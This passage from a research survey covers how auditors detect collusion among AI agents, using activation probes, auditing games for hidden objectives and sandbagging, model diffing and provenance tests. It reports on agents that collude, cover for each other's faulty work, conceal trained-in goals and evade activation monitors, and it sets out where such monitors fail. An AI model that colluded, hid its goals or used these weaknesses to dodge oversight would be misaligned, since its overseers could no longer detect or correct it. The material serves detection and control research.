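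This search can fail if the two sides use different signals, or if the network sends its signal only in circumstances that the auditor doesn't recreate. Replaying an old message also won't work if the signal changes every round, as it would if the agents computed it from a secret key like the one that Xu and colleagues gave their colluding bidders.

### Genes and gradients

Gradient training differs from biological evolution in what it rewards. A gene spreads if its bearers leave more copies of it, whichever bearer benefits. Gradient training changes a network's weights according to the reward for that network's own actions, which need not include its copies' gains. In the Kimi experiment, an answer that exploited the network's copies scored above average, so training reinforced it.

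A different reward would have favored cooperation. If each copy received the sum of both scores, its reward would be 2 if both cooperated, 1 if only one did and 0 if neither did. Cooperating would then add 1 whatever the other copy did. The learning method also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work in which a form of Q-learning learned to defect against an exact copy, while some other methods learned to cooperate. So an auditor can't infer that a network learned to cooperate with its copies just from knowing that it trained against them.

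Training may also fail to remove cooperation that was already there. The researchers who trained Kimi point out that if a model always cooperated with its copies, every answer in a group would get the same score, and their method would have no defecting answers to reinforce. A network could therefore still cooperate with its copies after many rounds of training that favours defection.

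## Reading coordination from a network's activations

A network that coordinates only after a secret signal can pass every behavioural test that leaves the signal out. An auditor who has the weights can also examine the network's activations. If coordinating agents compute something that other agents don't, a classifier trained on activations may be able to tell them apart. This method could help most with language models, because no auditor could test them on every input they might receive.

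### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, each list has 5,120 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and predicts something about the agent, such as whether it is colluding.

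Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on discussions in which two of four agents had secret instructions to collude. They recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages and rescaled each activation to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, which looks for weights w that make the following probability high for colluders and low for honest agents:

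probability of colluding = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀z₅₁₂₀))

The z values are the rescaled activations and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

The training set had only 144 examples, from 36 usable runs with two colluders and two honest agents each. With so many more activations than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe's results are therefore informative only on discussions it wasn't trained on. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

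### Combining the agents' scores

An auditor who wants a verdict on the whole group has to combine the agents' results. Rose and colleagues tried five ways:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A second classifier, trained on the scores' average, range and variance and on the Deception Split |
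| Sorted Concatenation | A second classifier, trained on all the agents' activations in order of their scores |
| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are to one another, ignoring the scores |

Suppose the agents in one group score 3, 0, 0 and 0, and those in another score 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. Deception Split gives both groups 1.5, but Peak Suspicion gives the first 3 and the second 1.5. If an honest agent often reaches 1.5 by chance, Peak Suspicion will miss the second group. Peak Suspicion suits cases where one agent stands out, while Deception Split suits cases where two stand out equally. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength.

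### Results on NARCBench

They tested these methods on NARCBench, a three-part benchmark they built. The first part has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee chooses which of two patients will get a liver, and two members have private instructions to favour the patient a major donor wants to help. The second part has six kinds of task with a different structure. For example, a programmer submits code with a hidden security flaw, and an accomplice reviews it without mentioning the flaw. In the third part, one blackjack player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through casual conversation. One pair agreed that a complaint about the weather would mean a bad count.

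The probes trained only on the committees. The table gives the AUROC of the worst and best of the five methods for each model:

| Model | Committees in unseen fields | Six new kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
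| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The GPT-OSS-20B figures cover only three of the six kinds of new task, because the model refused to collude or failed to do it properly in the other three.

The best results in the table are somewhat optimistic, since an auditor would have to choose a method before knowing which one works. Three methods came first on the new tasks, depending on the model. A bad choice can be worse than guessing. When GPT-OSS-20B agents prepared a research report, Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked the honest groups as more suspicious.

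A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. On the new tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This figure is rough because there were at most 36 honest runs to test on, so a 1% rate meant allowing no false alarms.

The five methods did worse on the new tasks when Rose and colleagues put two colluders among eight agents instead of four, scoring between 0.45 and 0.64. They still detected the blackjack teams almost perfectly.

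In the blackjack games, the probes had a clear advantage over reading the conversation. A judge built on Qwen3-32B caught one of the 20 colluding teams. Claude Sonnet 5 found all 20 without false alarms when it was given examples of card counting, but only 11 when it was given examples from the committees, where the probes' examples also came from.

In those games, the probes may have been detecting the attempt to coordinate, or only the instruction to do so, rather than successful coordination. If a team's scheme worked, the partner's bets should have risen with the count, but the correlation was above 0.5 in only 11 of the 20 games. In one game it was −0.88, so the partner was betting more when the count was bad. The probes' ranking was near-perfect even with these games included, so they were not detecting whether the scheme worked.

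### Collusion that nobody requested

Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on collusion that arose without an instruction. They used a setting from Shi and colleagues in which two agents check each other's work, but a bug prevents them from sending enough information for a proper check. Sometimes an agent approves the other's work anyway. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent's behavior counted as collusion.

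Sorted Concatenation scored 0.73 on these rounds and Activation Alignment scored 0.64. The other three methods scored between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Even the 0.73 might not reflect collusion, because Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were deliberately covering for each other or just judging badly.

They also simulated part of the Hugging Face incident by leaving a request for help on a message board that agents could read. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The five methods scored between 0.55 and 0.74, but with so few positive cases, these scores are very weak evidence. For this test, they applied a probe trained on Qwen3-32B to a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, by cutting the activation lists to the same length. The hundredth activation in one model has no particular connection to the hundredth in another, so there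 was little reason to expect this to work.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested their own probe on episodes released by Shi and colleagues. It scored 0.50, while a simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. This seems to conflict with Rose and colleagues' report that agents stated such reasoning in only two of 229 collusive rounds. The results may differ because Rose and colleagues generated their own runs and searched only the agents' justifications and later reflections. In either case, probes trained on instructed collusion were at best weak detectors of collusion without instructions.

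### A probe learns whatever differs between the groups

If every colluder in the training data had the same name, a probe could score perfectly by recognising that name. Rose and colleagues guarded against such shortcuts by varying the names and giving some honest agents forceful personalities, so that forceful language would not identify a colluder. They also gave all four agents the same final request. But each colluder's system prompt, the text a model reads before the conversation, still contained its secret instruction, which could affect every activation they recorded.

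As a further check, they randomly split the honest agents into two halves and trained a probe to tell them apart, and the probe failed, as it should. This makes some data-processing errors less likely, but it doesn't show whether the original probe was responding to the secret instruction, because neither half had one.

An experiment with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used 200 prompts based on the committee scenarios, half of which included instructions to collude. A classifier that used only word frequencies easily separated the two groups, mainly by picking up the words for the option that colluders had to promote. The probes found only a weak signal, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.66 depending on the layer, and between 0.55 and 0.63 when tested on scenarios excluded entirely from training. The model had just read text that distinguished the groups, so a weak probe result doesn't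 show that a model lacks the relevant information. The researchers also labelled agents by their instructions without checking whether they would have followed them, so some of the labelled colluders might not have colluded.

Mohsin and Rahman turn this problem into a general rule. A probe's score on a comparison is evidence about a particular cause only if the two groups differ in that cause and nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result. Their table of contrasts, slightly simplified here, applies the rule to collusion:

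| Groups compared | What a high score could reflect |
|---|---|
| Colluders and ordinary honest agents | The instruction, the goal or the decision to act |
| Colluders and agents that refused the same instruction | A note about the refusal, the goal or the decision |
| The same two groups, with the instruction and private messages removed | Only what the agents wrote |
| Agents with the same collusion instruction, some of which acted on it | The decision |
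| Agents free to choose, some of which joined | The decision |
| Agents with a goal trained into their weights and agents with honest training | The goal, the decision or another trace of the training |
| Any groups, after the final vote | The outcome of the vote |

The comparisons in which only the decision differs are also imperfect. Nobody assigns the decision at random, so Mohsin and Rahman have to infer it from what the agents do. They draw conclusions only where several comparisons agree.

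The last row of the table describes an easy mistake. If success means that every colluder votes for a chosen option, a rule that flags any group with a vote for that option will look like an excellent detector. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee experiments, this rule had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. They say that NARCBench's committee scenarios have the same flaw. The latest version of the NARCBench paper says in one place that the recorded activations come from the discussion rounds and in another that they come from the final vote, so it's unclear how far the criticism still applies.

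### Agents that received the instruction and refused it

To separate the instruction to collude from the decision to do so, Mohsin and Rahman ran new committee discussions among three to eight instances of Qwen3-14B. They gave some agents the full collusion instruction, an invitation to a private channel, and a note saying that the agents had decided not to take part. These agents then used the channel to refuse.

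A probe trained in the published way, on colluders and honest agents, couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The study's own version of AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal ones, had a similar result. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents without any special instruction.

A "hard-negative" probe, trained with refusers and other innocent agents added as negative examples, separated colluders from refusers perfectly. It caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But it could have done this by detecting the collusion instruction and whether the refusal note was present.

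Mohsin and Rahman tested this by deleting the instruction and the private messages. They reran the model on the same public messages, now with an ordinary honest agent's context, and recorded new activations. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three replications, to 0.75 in a code-review task and to 0.77 and 0.80 in two larger models, so the probe does detect something besides the instruction. Part of each drop may also come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input.

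Comparing colluders that acted with those that didn't supports the same conclusion. The hard-negative probe flagged 90% of cases where the colluders acted, compared with 59% of cases where agents received the instruction but made no private deal and did not vote for the chosen option.

### Agents that chose for themselves

In another set of discussions, the selected agents all received the collusion instruction and a sentence saying that the decision was theirs. By a loose standard, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Mohsin and Rahman trained a "decision" probe to distinguish the refusers from the 674 clearest joiners. The probe couldn't separate the two groups by detecting the instruction, because both had received the same one.

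| AUROC | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Free choosers: joiners and refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and instructed refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and instructed refusers, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The 0.98 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents had already told their partners in private whether they would join, and those messages were still in their context. The 0.73 result is better evidence that activations contain information about the decision itself, though differences in the agents' public messages could still reveal it.

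The decision probe is a weak alarm. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 19% of collusion attempts. Adding more kinds of honest agent to its training data raised this to 45%, but Mohsin and Rahman describe these additions as exploratory, meaning they chose the best version after seeing the results. Training on more joiners didn't help. The probe made its worst mistakes on honest agents that coordinated through a private channel, and Mohsin and Rahman think it detects private agreement more than any intention to deceive. This is less of a drawback for an auditor who wants to find coordination before deciding whether to call it collusion.

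If one group in 1,000 colludes, 100,000 groups would include 100 colluding ones. The probe would correctly flag 45 of them and wrongly flag 999 other groups, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

### A goal trained into the weights

All the agents in these tests had instructions in their prompts, but an agent that learned to coordinate in training would have its strategy in its weights. Anthropic had already reported in 2024 that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", single models that researchers had trained to switch to harmful behaviour when they met a trigger.

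Mohsin and Rahman extended the idea to groups. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-14B on the replies of colluders that had acted on their instruction, with the instruction deleted from the text. They trained another version in the same way on the replies of honest coordinators. They then tested each version in committees on ten scenarios that neither had seen, using prompts that didn't mention collusion. In a pilot, the version with the implanted goal voted 96% of the time for the option that the evidence didn't support, while the honest version never did.

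The probes had trained only on instructed agents, but both could distinguish the two versions. Mohsin and Rahman had published the test and its success criterion before training either version. They also checked whether the probes were just picking up open arguments for the wrong option:

| Messages included (AUROC) | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| All public messages | 0.995 | 0.928 |
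| Only those before any colluder argued for the option in public | 0.991 | 0.891 |
| Only those before any colluder argued for it in public or in private | 0.970 | 0.668 |

A word-based classifier trained on these same discussions reached 0.807 on all the messages, so the probes detected more than the wording alone. In the strictest comparison, which had only 133 messages from agents with the implanted goal, the decision probe's result could not be distinguished from guessing.

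This is the closest any of these experiments comes to detecting a learned strategy, but there are several other explanations for the 0.995. Mohsin and Rahman point out that colluders and honest coordinators may have written in different styles. Fine-tuning would then have left traces of those styles in the weights, and the probe might be detecting those traces. The decision probe's lower score is some evidence against this explanation, because that probe was trained on a different comparison, but the score doesn't rule it out.

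The fine-tuning may also have recreated the effect of the instruction. The model learned to imitate agents that had been given an instruction to collude, without receiving the instruction itself. It could do this by entering the internal state that the instruction used to produce. A probe that detects that state would succeed on this model, but it might fail on a network whose strategy never came from an instruction.

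The test also doesn't show that the goal was a coordinated one. Mohsin and Rahman say the model learned to work with partners to push the option that the evidence doesn't support, which they consider closer to sabotage than to ordinary collusion. Their benchmark includes agents that receive the collusion instruction but act alone, and an early version of their probe caught every such agent. They did not train a third version of the model on these lone deceivers' replies. If a probe gave that version the same scores as the implanted colluders, the probe would be detecting bad intentions rather than coordination.

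The probes and the fine-tuned models also shared a committee task and a base model, which probably made detection easier. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Boxo and colleagues in which probes trained on more general examples scored only 0.50 to 0.57 on a behaviour trained into a model's weights.

An intervention gives some evidence that the direction found by the probe contributes to collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman removed it from the activations of agents instructed to collude, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26% of attempts. Removing a random direction had no comparable effect. But adding the probe's direction to the activations of agents that refused to collude did not make them do so, even at strengths that garbled their text. From all their results, Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probes mainly detect an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, and to a smaller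 extent its decision to act. They note that they did not test this interpretation directly.

### Using a probe without a training record

The 0.995 comes from comparing a network that has an implanted goal with an honest version of the same network. An auditor who has only the finished network can't make that comparison, and must decide whether its score alone is high enough to be suspicious. Mohsin and Rahman used a threshold set to give 1% false alarms on their instructed agents. At that threshold, the hard-negative probe flagged every group with the implanted goal, but also 21% of groups with the honest version and 28% of groups with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms, but caught only 14% of the groups it should have flagged.

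Thresholds were also less reliable in milder conditions. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the committees gave 2.5% on the code-review task, and a threshold chosen on code review gave 4% on the committees. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, and told the colluders to evade it, one of their detectors caught 55% of attempts instead of 87%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but doing so requires examples of honest behaviour from the network under test.

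A planted goal also differs from a strategy that emerged from co-training. The researchers chose the goal, wrote it down as an instruction and trained the model on examples of agents following it. In co-training, a network may hold its price only because undercutting earned less during training. It may have no representation of a secret plan or of anyone it is harming. A probe trained on agents with a secret plan could miss this coordination, even if the network reliably punishes undercuts. Mohsin and Rahman cite related work by Haralambiev, in which a model that had learned to believe in its harmful goal could evade probes. They say it is still unknown whether probes can detect collusion that a model develops by itself.

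Training a new probe for the network requires labelled examples of it coordinating and not coordinating. These might come from earlier checkpoints or logs of play with different partners in the training record. Without that record, the auditor could try to create examples with behavioural tests. For instance, the auditor could record a language-model pricing agent's activations when a rival undercuts its price and when the rival keeps its price steady. But the prompts would then contain different rival prices, so the probe could learn to recognise an undercut rather than the agent's strategy.

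The free-choice experiment suggests a better design. The auditor could give the agent the same history of undercutting many times and sort its answers by whether it retaliates. The prompts would then be identical, but the probe might still learn only which price the agent was about to write. The auditor would therefore need to check that the probe also works when coordinating calls for a different price. This design also requires an agent whose answers vary. There are no negative examples if the agent always retaliates, and no positive ones if it retaliates only after a signal the auditor doesn't know.

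## Reconstructing a missing training history

A training record would help an auditor see who a network's partners were and whether training reinforced a pattern because it increased reward or left it there by accident. Without the record, the auditor has to infer both from the finished network, related networks and new training runs.

### How much auditors find without the record

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and test whether investigators find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model held 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

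Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of evidence helped, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent that could repeat the search many times. They made 56 models from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting each one and two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. The agent could talk to a model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

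The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped a little on the easiest models but, on average, hurt performance on models with the stronger concealment training.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of networks, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and were then penalised for confessing. An auditor without the training record doesn't know which kind of network they are examining, so they can't tell how strongly a failed search suggests that the behaviour is absent.

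Searches can also produce false positives. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models were hiding their abilities and others were harmless decoys. The investigators classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three decoys as hiding their abilities. When they could also train the models, they classified two of five correctly.

None of the AuditBench behaviours involves coordinating with another agent during a task. Researchers also chose each behaviour and trained it in directly, as with the planted collusive goals that probes detected. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. Co-training would be expected to produce the more diffuse kind.

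### Asking the network about its past

A language model can sometimes describe what it learned. Before the concealment training, the AuditBench models often described their hidden behaviour when asked directly. But when the researchers shifted activations in a direction associated with honest answers, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to them. When a tool made the models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. The lower figure came from a model that was trained only on its own replies in the demonstrations, so a network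 may reveal something about its partners even if it was never trained to write their messages.

An auditor could try this on a pricing agent that exchanges messages, by having it write the rival firm's messages and looking for recurring names, phrases or opening offers. These would only be leads, because the model could have picked them up from ordinary text. The method wouldn't work on a small pricing network that outputs only prices.

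### Comparing the network with a relative

The search is easier if the auditor has a second network that lacks the suspected training. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two similar networks, one of them on data that included a hidden harmful behaviour. Both did about equally well on harmless data, and another team had to pick out the compromised one. For image networks, the second team was right every time when it had hints about the behaviour and used methods based on adversarial attacks, which alter an input to provoke errors.

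*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* (ICML 2026) found that few of these methods carried over to language models, where effective audits again needed hints. Someone investigating coordination has a hint, since the behaviour should show up in responses to other agents, but will rarely have a matching network without the behaviour for comparison.

The original base model is easier to get, at least if a firm fine-tuned a public checkpoint. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed 10,000 ordinary web texts to a base model and its fine-tuned version. At each of the first five tokens they calculated

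difference = average of (fine-tuned activations − base activations)

They translated this difference into related words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions, and the answers drifted towards the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking began writing about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

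An AI agent that received these results and could query the models five times identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Without the results, an agent with 50 queries did so for 39%. Every model had been narrowly fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every fine-tuning text, the traces weakened, and no agent's average grade rose above the minimum for naming the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

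*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. At every position in a sample of web text, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. It found more relevant words than the activation method did, even when unrelated texts outnumbered the fine-tuning texts by two to one.

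On an open copy of the model from the Marks game, the method found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" is a strong clue, but "aluminum" is a weaker one. The model believed that answers mentioning a chemical element score better if they quote its atomic number, and an investigator without the list of beliefs would struggle to guess this from that word.

These comparisons might show that somebody fine-tuned a pricing agent on markets and rivals. They would be less likely to show what the agent learned to do, because games that train an agent to undercut its rivals could use the same vocabulary as games that train it to punish undercutting.

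If the base model is missing too, the auditor needs another reference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also from ICML 2026, reports a method that can replace the base model with a reference given a safety prompt. Its gains on AuditBench were mainly for models trained on documents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison of internal features to models with different architectures. The differences then include everything the two developers did differently, and coordination would be only one of them.

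### Testing whether two networks share an ancestor

If the auditor suspects that two firms' networks share a training history, comparing their weights can help test this. The order of the hidden units in each layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them together with their connections leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If both networks were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, similar units should still be in the same positions, because fine-tuning adjusts each unit in place. Networks that started from separate random weights would match this way only by chance.

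Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. It pairs every unit in one network with a similar unit in the other and measures how well the pairing preserves the original order:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [h(h² − 1)]

Here h is the number of units in the layer and d is the gap between a unit's position and its counterpart's. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if the networks were unrelated. It then combines the p-values across layers.

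Among 21 public models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after splitting from its ancestor. Under the test's assumptions, the auditor can set the false-alarm rate, so a threshold of 1% will flag 1% of unrelated pairs. An owner could evade this version by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues built another version that resists shuffling and works across architectures, but its error rate is estimated from trials with 141 unrelated pairs and is not proven.

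The test can't detect co-training. If two agents start from separate random weights and then play each other a million times, each affects the other only through its moves. Those moves don't depend on the order of the agent's hidden units, so playing together can't line up the two agents' units, and they will look unrelated however closely their strategies fit. Zhu and colleagues also count two models as independent if they trained on the same data from different starting weights, or if one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

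A shared ancestor is still worth finding because it can make coordination easier, as Luo and colleagues found with strangers that had started from identical random tables. An auditor can check such tables for a common start by comparing the cells that training hardly changed. Those cells keep roughly their starting values, so if two tables agree closely there, they probably began as the same table.

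### Testing for a particular parent model

An auditor who can only query the network can also use training order as evidence of whether it came from a particular developer's training run. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled its training data, an unrelated model should not do better on the late examples than on the early ones.

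Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measure how probable the suspect model finds each of the developer's examples, then calculate the correlation r between that probability and the example's place in the order. With n examples, the strength of the evidence is

t = r × √[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)]

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. If r is 0.01, 10,000 examples give a t of 1, which chance alone would reach about one time in six. A million examples give a t of 10, which chance would practically never produce. Of 41 models tested from two public families, 35 had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. Some of the other six had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

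The method can make up for a missing record only if somebody kept the suspected parent's training data in the order it was used. It can also expose a false record. The results strongly suggest that one widely used research model was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one listed in its documentation.

A former partner's logs also record part of the missing network's training history if the other firm kept its training games in order. However, the games were not shuffled, so their order can't support the same test. The late games show two players that have nearly finished learning, so any network with a similar final policy would assign higher probability to those moves than to earlier ones, whether or not it took part. A valid test would need something in the log that came in random order, such as random shifts in demand, and a small pricing network may not retain such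 details.

### By-products and adaptations

Even a full list of partners wouldn't explain why a pattern exists. Evolutionary biologists face the same difficulty, because they have the organism but seldom a record of the selection that shaped it. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues for explaining almost every trait as an adaptation. Their best-known example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular surfaces between the arches that support a dome. Setting a round dome on arches always creates spandrels, but the mosaics in St Mark's fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around the mosaics.

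The price drop that follows an undercut may also be a spandrel, since lowering the price against a cheaper rival usually raises profit immediately, whether or not it discourages the rival. Other responses may be left over from early learning in situations that the agents later stopped visiting. A response can make undercutting unprofitable regardless of how it arose. The best-response calculation measures this current effect but does not show the response's origin.

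A regulator concerned only with current prices may not care how the behaviour arose, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether the next training run will produce it again and which part of the training to change.

Gould and Lewontin also complained that when one adaptive explanation failed, its supporters simply proposed another. An auditor can do the same by interpreting a low price after a price cut as punishment for cheating, and a low price after a price rise as punishment for leaving the agreed price. Neither result could then contradict the explanation, so the auditor should decide in advance which responses would count as evidence against punishment.

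Biologists can test adaptive explanations by comparing species. Cacti in the Americas and some spurges in Africa both live in dry places and separately evolved thick stems that store water, which suggests that dry conditions favour such stems. Closely related species add less evidence because they may have inherited the trait from one ancestor. Similarly, ten pricing agents fine-tuned from one checkpoint are closer to one independent case than to ten. Zhu and colleagues' test can identify models that share a checkpoint in this way.

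### Rerunning the training

An auditor can also do what biologists rarely can, and repeat the history under controlled conditions. The basic experiment trains many similar networks, some with partners that learn and react and some without, and checks how often the pattern appears in each group. For the pricing game, three groups would be useful:

| Group | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|
| Two agents learn together, and each sees the other's last price | Nothing |
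| Two agents learn together, but each sees only its own last price | The ability to respond to a rival's price |
| One agent learns against a recording of a rival's prices | A rival that reacts |

If only the first group reaches high prices, responses to the rival probably help to produce them. If both groups do, simultaneous learning may be enough, as in the memoryless prisoner's dilemma where two agents cooperate by mistake. A pattern that also appears against the recording can arise without a rival that reacts, and may come from the demand formula, the permitted prices or the learning method.

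Earlier experiments suggest that the answer depends on the market. When agents couldn't respond to a rival, they priced almost competitively in the original game but earned high profits in some of Eschenbaum and colleagues' markets. The rerun therefore has to copy the original market closely.

Once the groups exist, the auditor can test which one the original network resembles. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a procedure of this kind for inferring what data a model learned from. The auditor trains many "shadow" models on two kinds of data, trains a classifier to tell from a model's answers which kind it had, and then runs the classifier on the audited model's answers. For pricing agents, the two kinds of data could be games against learning partners and games against recordings. If the two groups give similar answers, the classifier will be right only about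 half the time and the comparison will be useless.

### What a rerun shows about the original

A rerun shows what a training procedure tends to produce. To draw a conclusion about one finished network, the auditor also needs to know how plausible each history was beforehand:

odds of co-training, given the pattern = prior odds × (frequency with partners / frequency without)

How often training produces a punishing strategy can depend on settings that only the missing record contained. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price game, punishing strategies appeared in 55% of runs when exploration faded very slowly and in 1% when it faded quickly. Suppose they also appear in 10% of runs without a learning partner, and that the auditor starts with even odds of co-training. Finding a punishing strategy then raises the probability of co-training to 85% if exploration faded very slowly, but lowers it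 to 9% if exploration faded quickly.

The auditor should therefore run the experiment across the plausible training settings and report the range of results. Inspecting the trained network may help narrow those settings. In the pricing game, each update keeps 85% of a cell's old value, so only about 4% of the starting value remains after 20 updates. If the auditor knows the starting values, many cells still close to them suggest that exploration faded early.

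Training runs are much harder to repeat for large language models, because few auditors could afford even one. They could instead fine-tune some copies of a public checkpoint with partners and others without. That would test the effect of the fine-tuning, but any tendency to coordinate already present in the checkpoint would appear in every copy, and the experiment couldn't show where it came from.

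A pattern that fails to recur may just be rare. For example, only 2.4% of den Boer and colleagues' pairs learned grim trigger. An auditor who had one of those pairs and repeated the right training 30 times would have a 48% chance of never seeing grim trigger again.

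## Training and testing on diverse populations

The pricing agents mostly stopped coordinating when they met new partners. This suggests a way to prevent coordination from the start, by training every network with many different partners. As an argument, the proposal has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Coordination that a network learns in a fixed group fits only that group.
2. Varied partners keep the network from fitting any one group.
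3. So a network trained on a diverse population will not carry unwanted coordination into the market.

Most of the evidence on the premises comes from research with the opposite aim, which is to build agents that coordinate well with partners they have never encountered. This is called zero-shot coordination.

### Conventions that only one pair understands

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out a partner's cards of one colour or number, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in order. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired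 with one another. In one pair of different agents, the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

That is a proportional loss of 89%, compared with 34% in the laser-tag game, and it supports the first premise. But a network can also learn habits in a fixed group that work outside it. When Hu and colleagues gave the agents the extra task of predicting whether each card was playable, the agents' average score with strangers rose to 17.65, even though they still trained only by self-play. The pricing agents that saw only their own last price also kept their high prices with new partners.

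### Relabelling the game

A simpler game shows where private conventions come from. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play leads a network to choose one of the nine, because that scores highest when it plays with itself. Two networks trained separately then match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one with a different value from the others.

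Other-Play leads networks to that lever by changing the partner they train with. If J is the score of two policies playing together, the two methods look for the policies that maximise

self-play: J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every φ

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. A network that prefers one of the nine equal levers now meets a partner that prefers a random one of them. It earns 0.11, so training moves it to the 0.9 lever.

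In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. The table gives average scores for twelve agents of each kind:

| Training | With training partner | With other agents of the same kind | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

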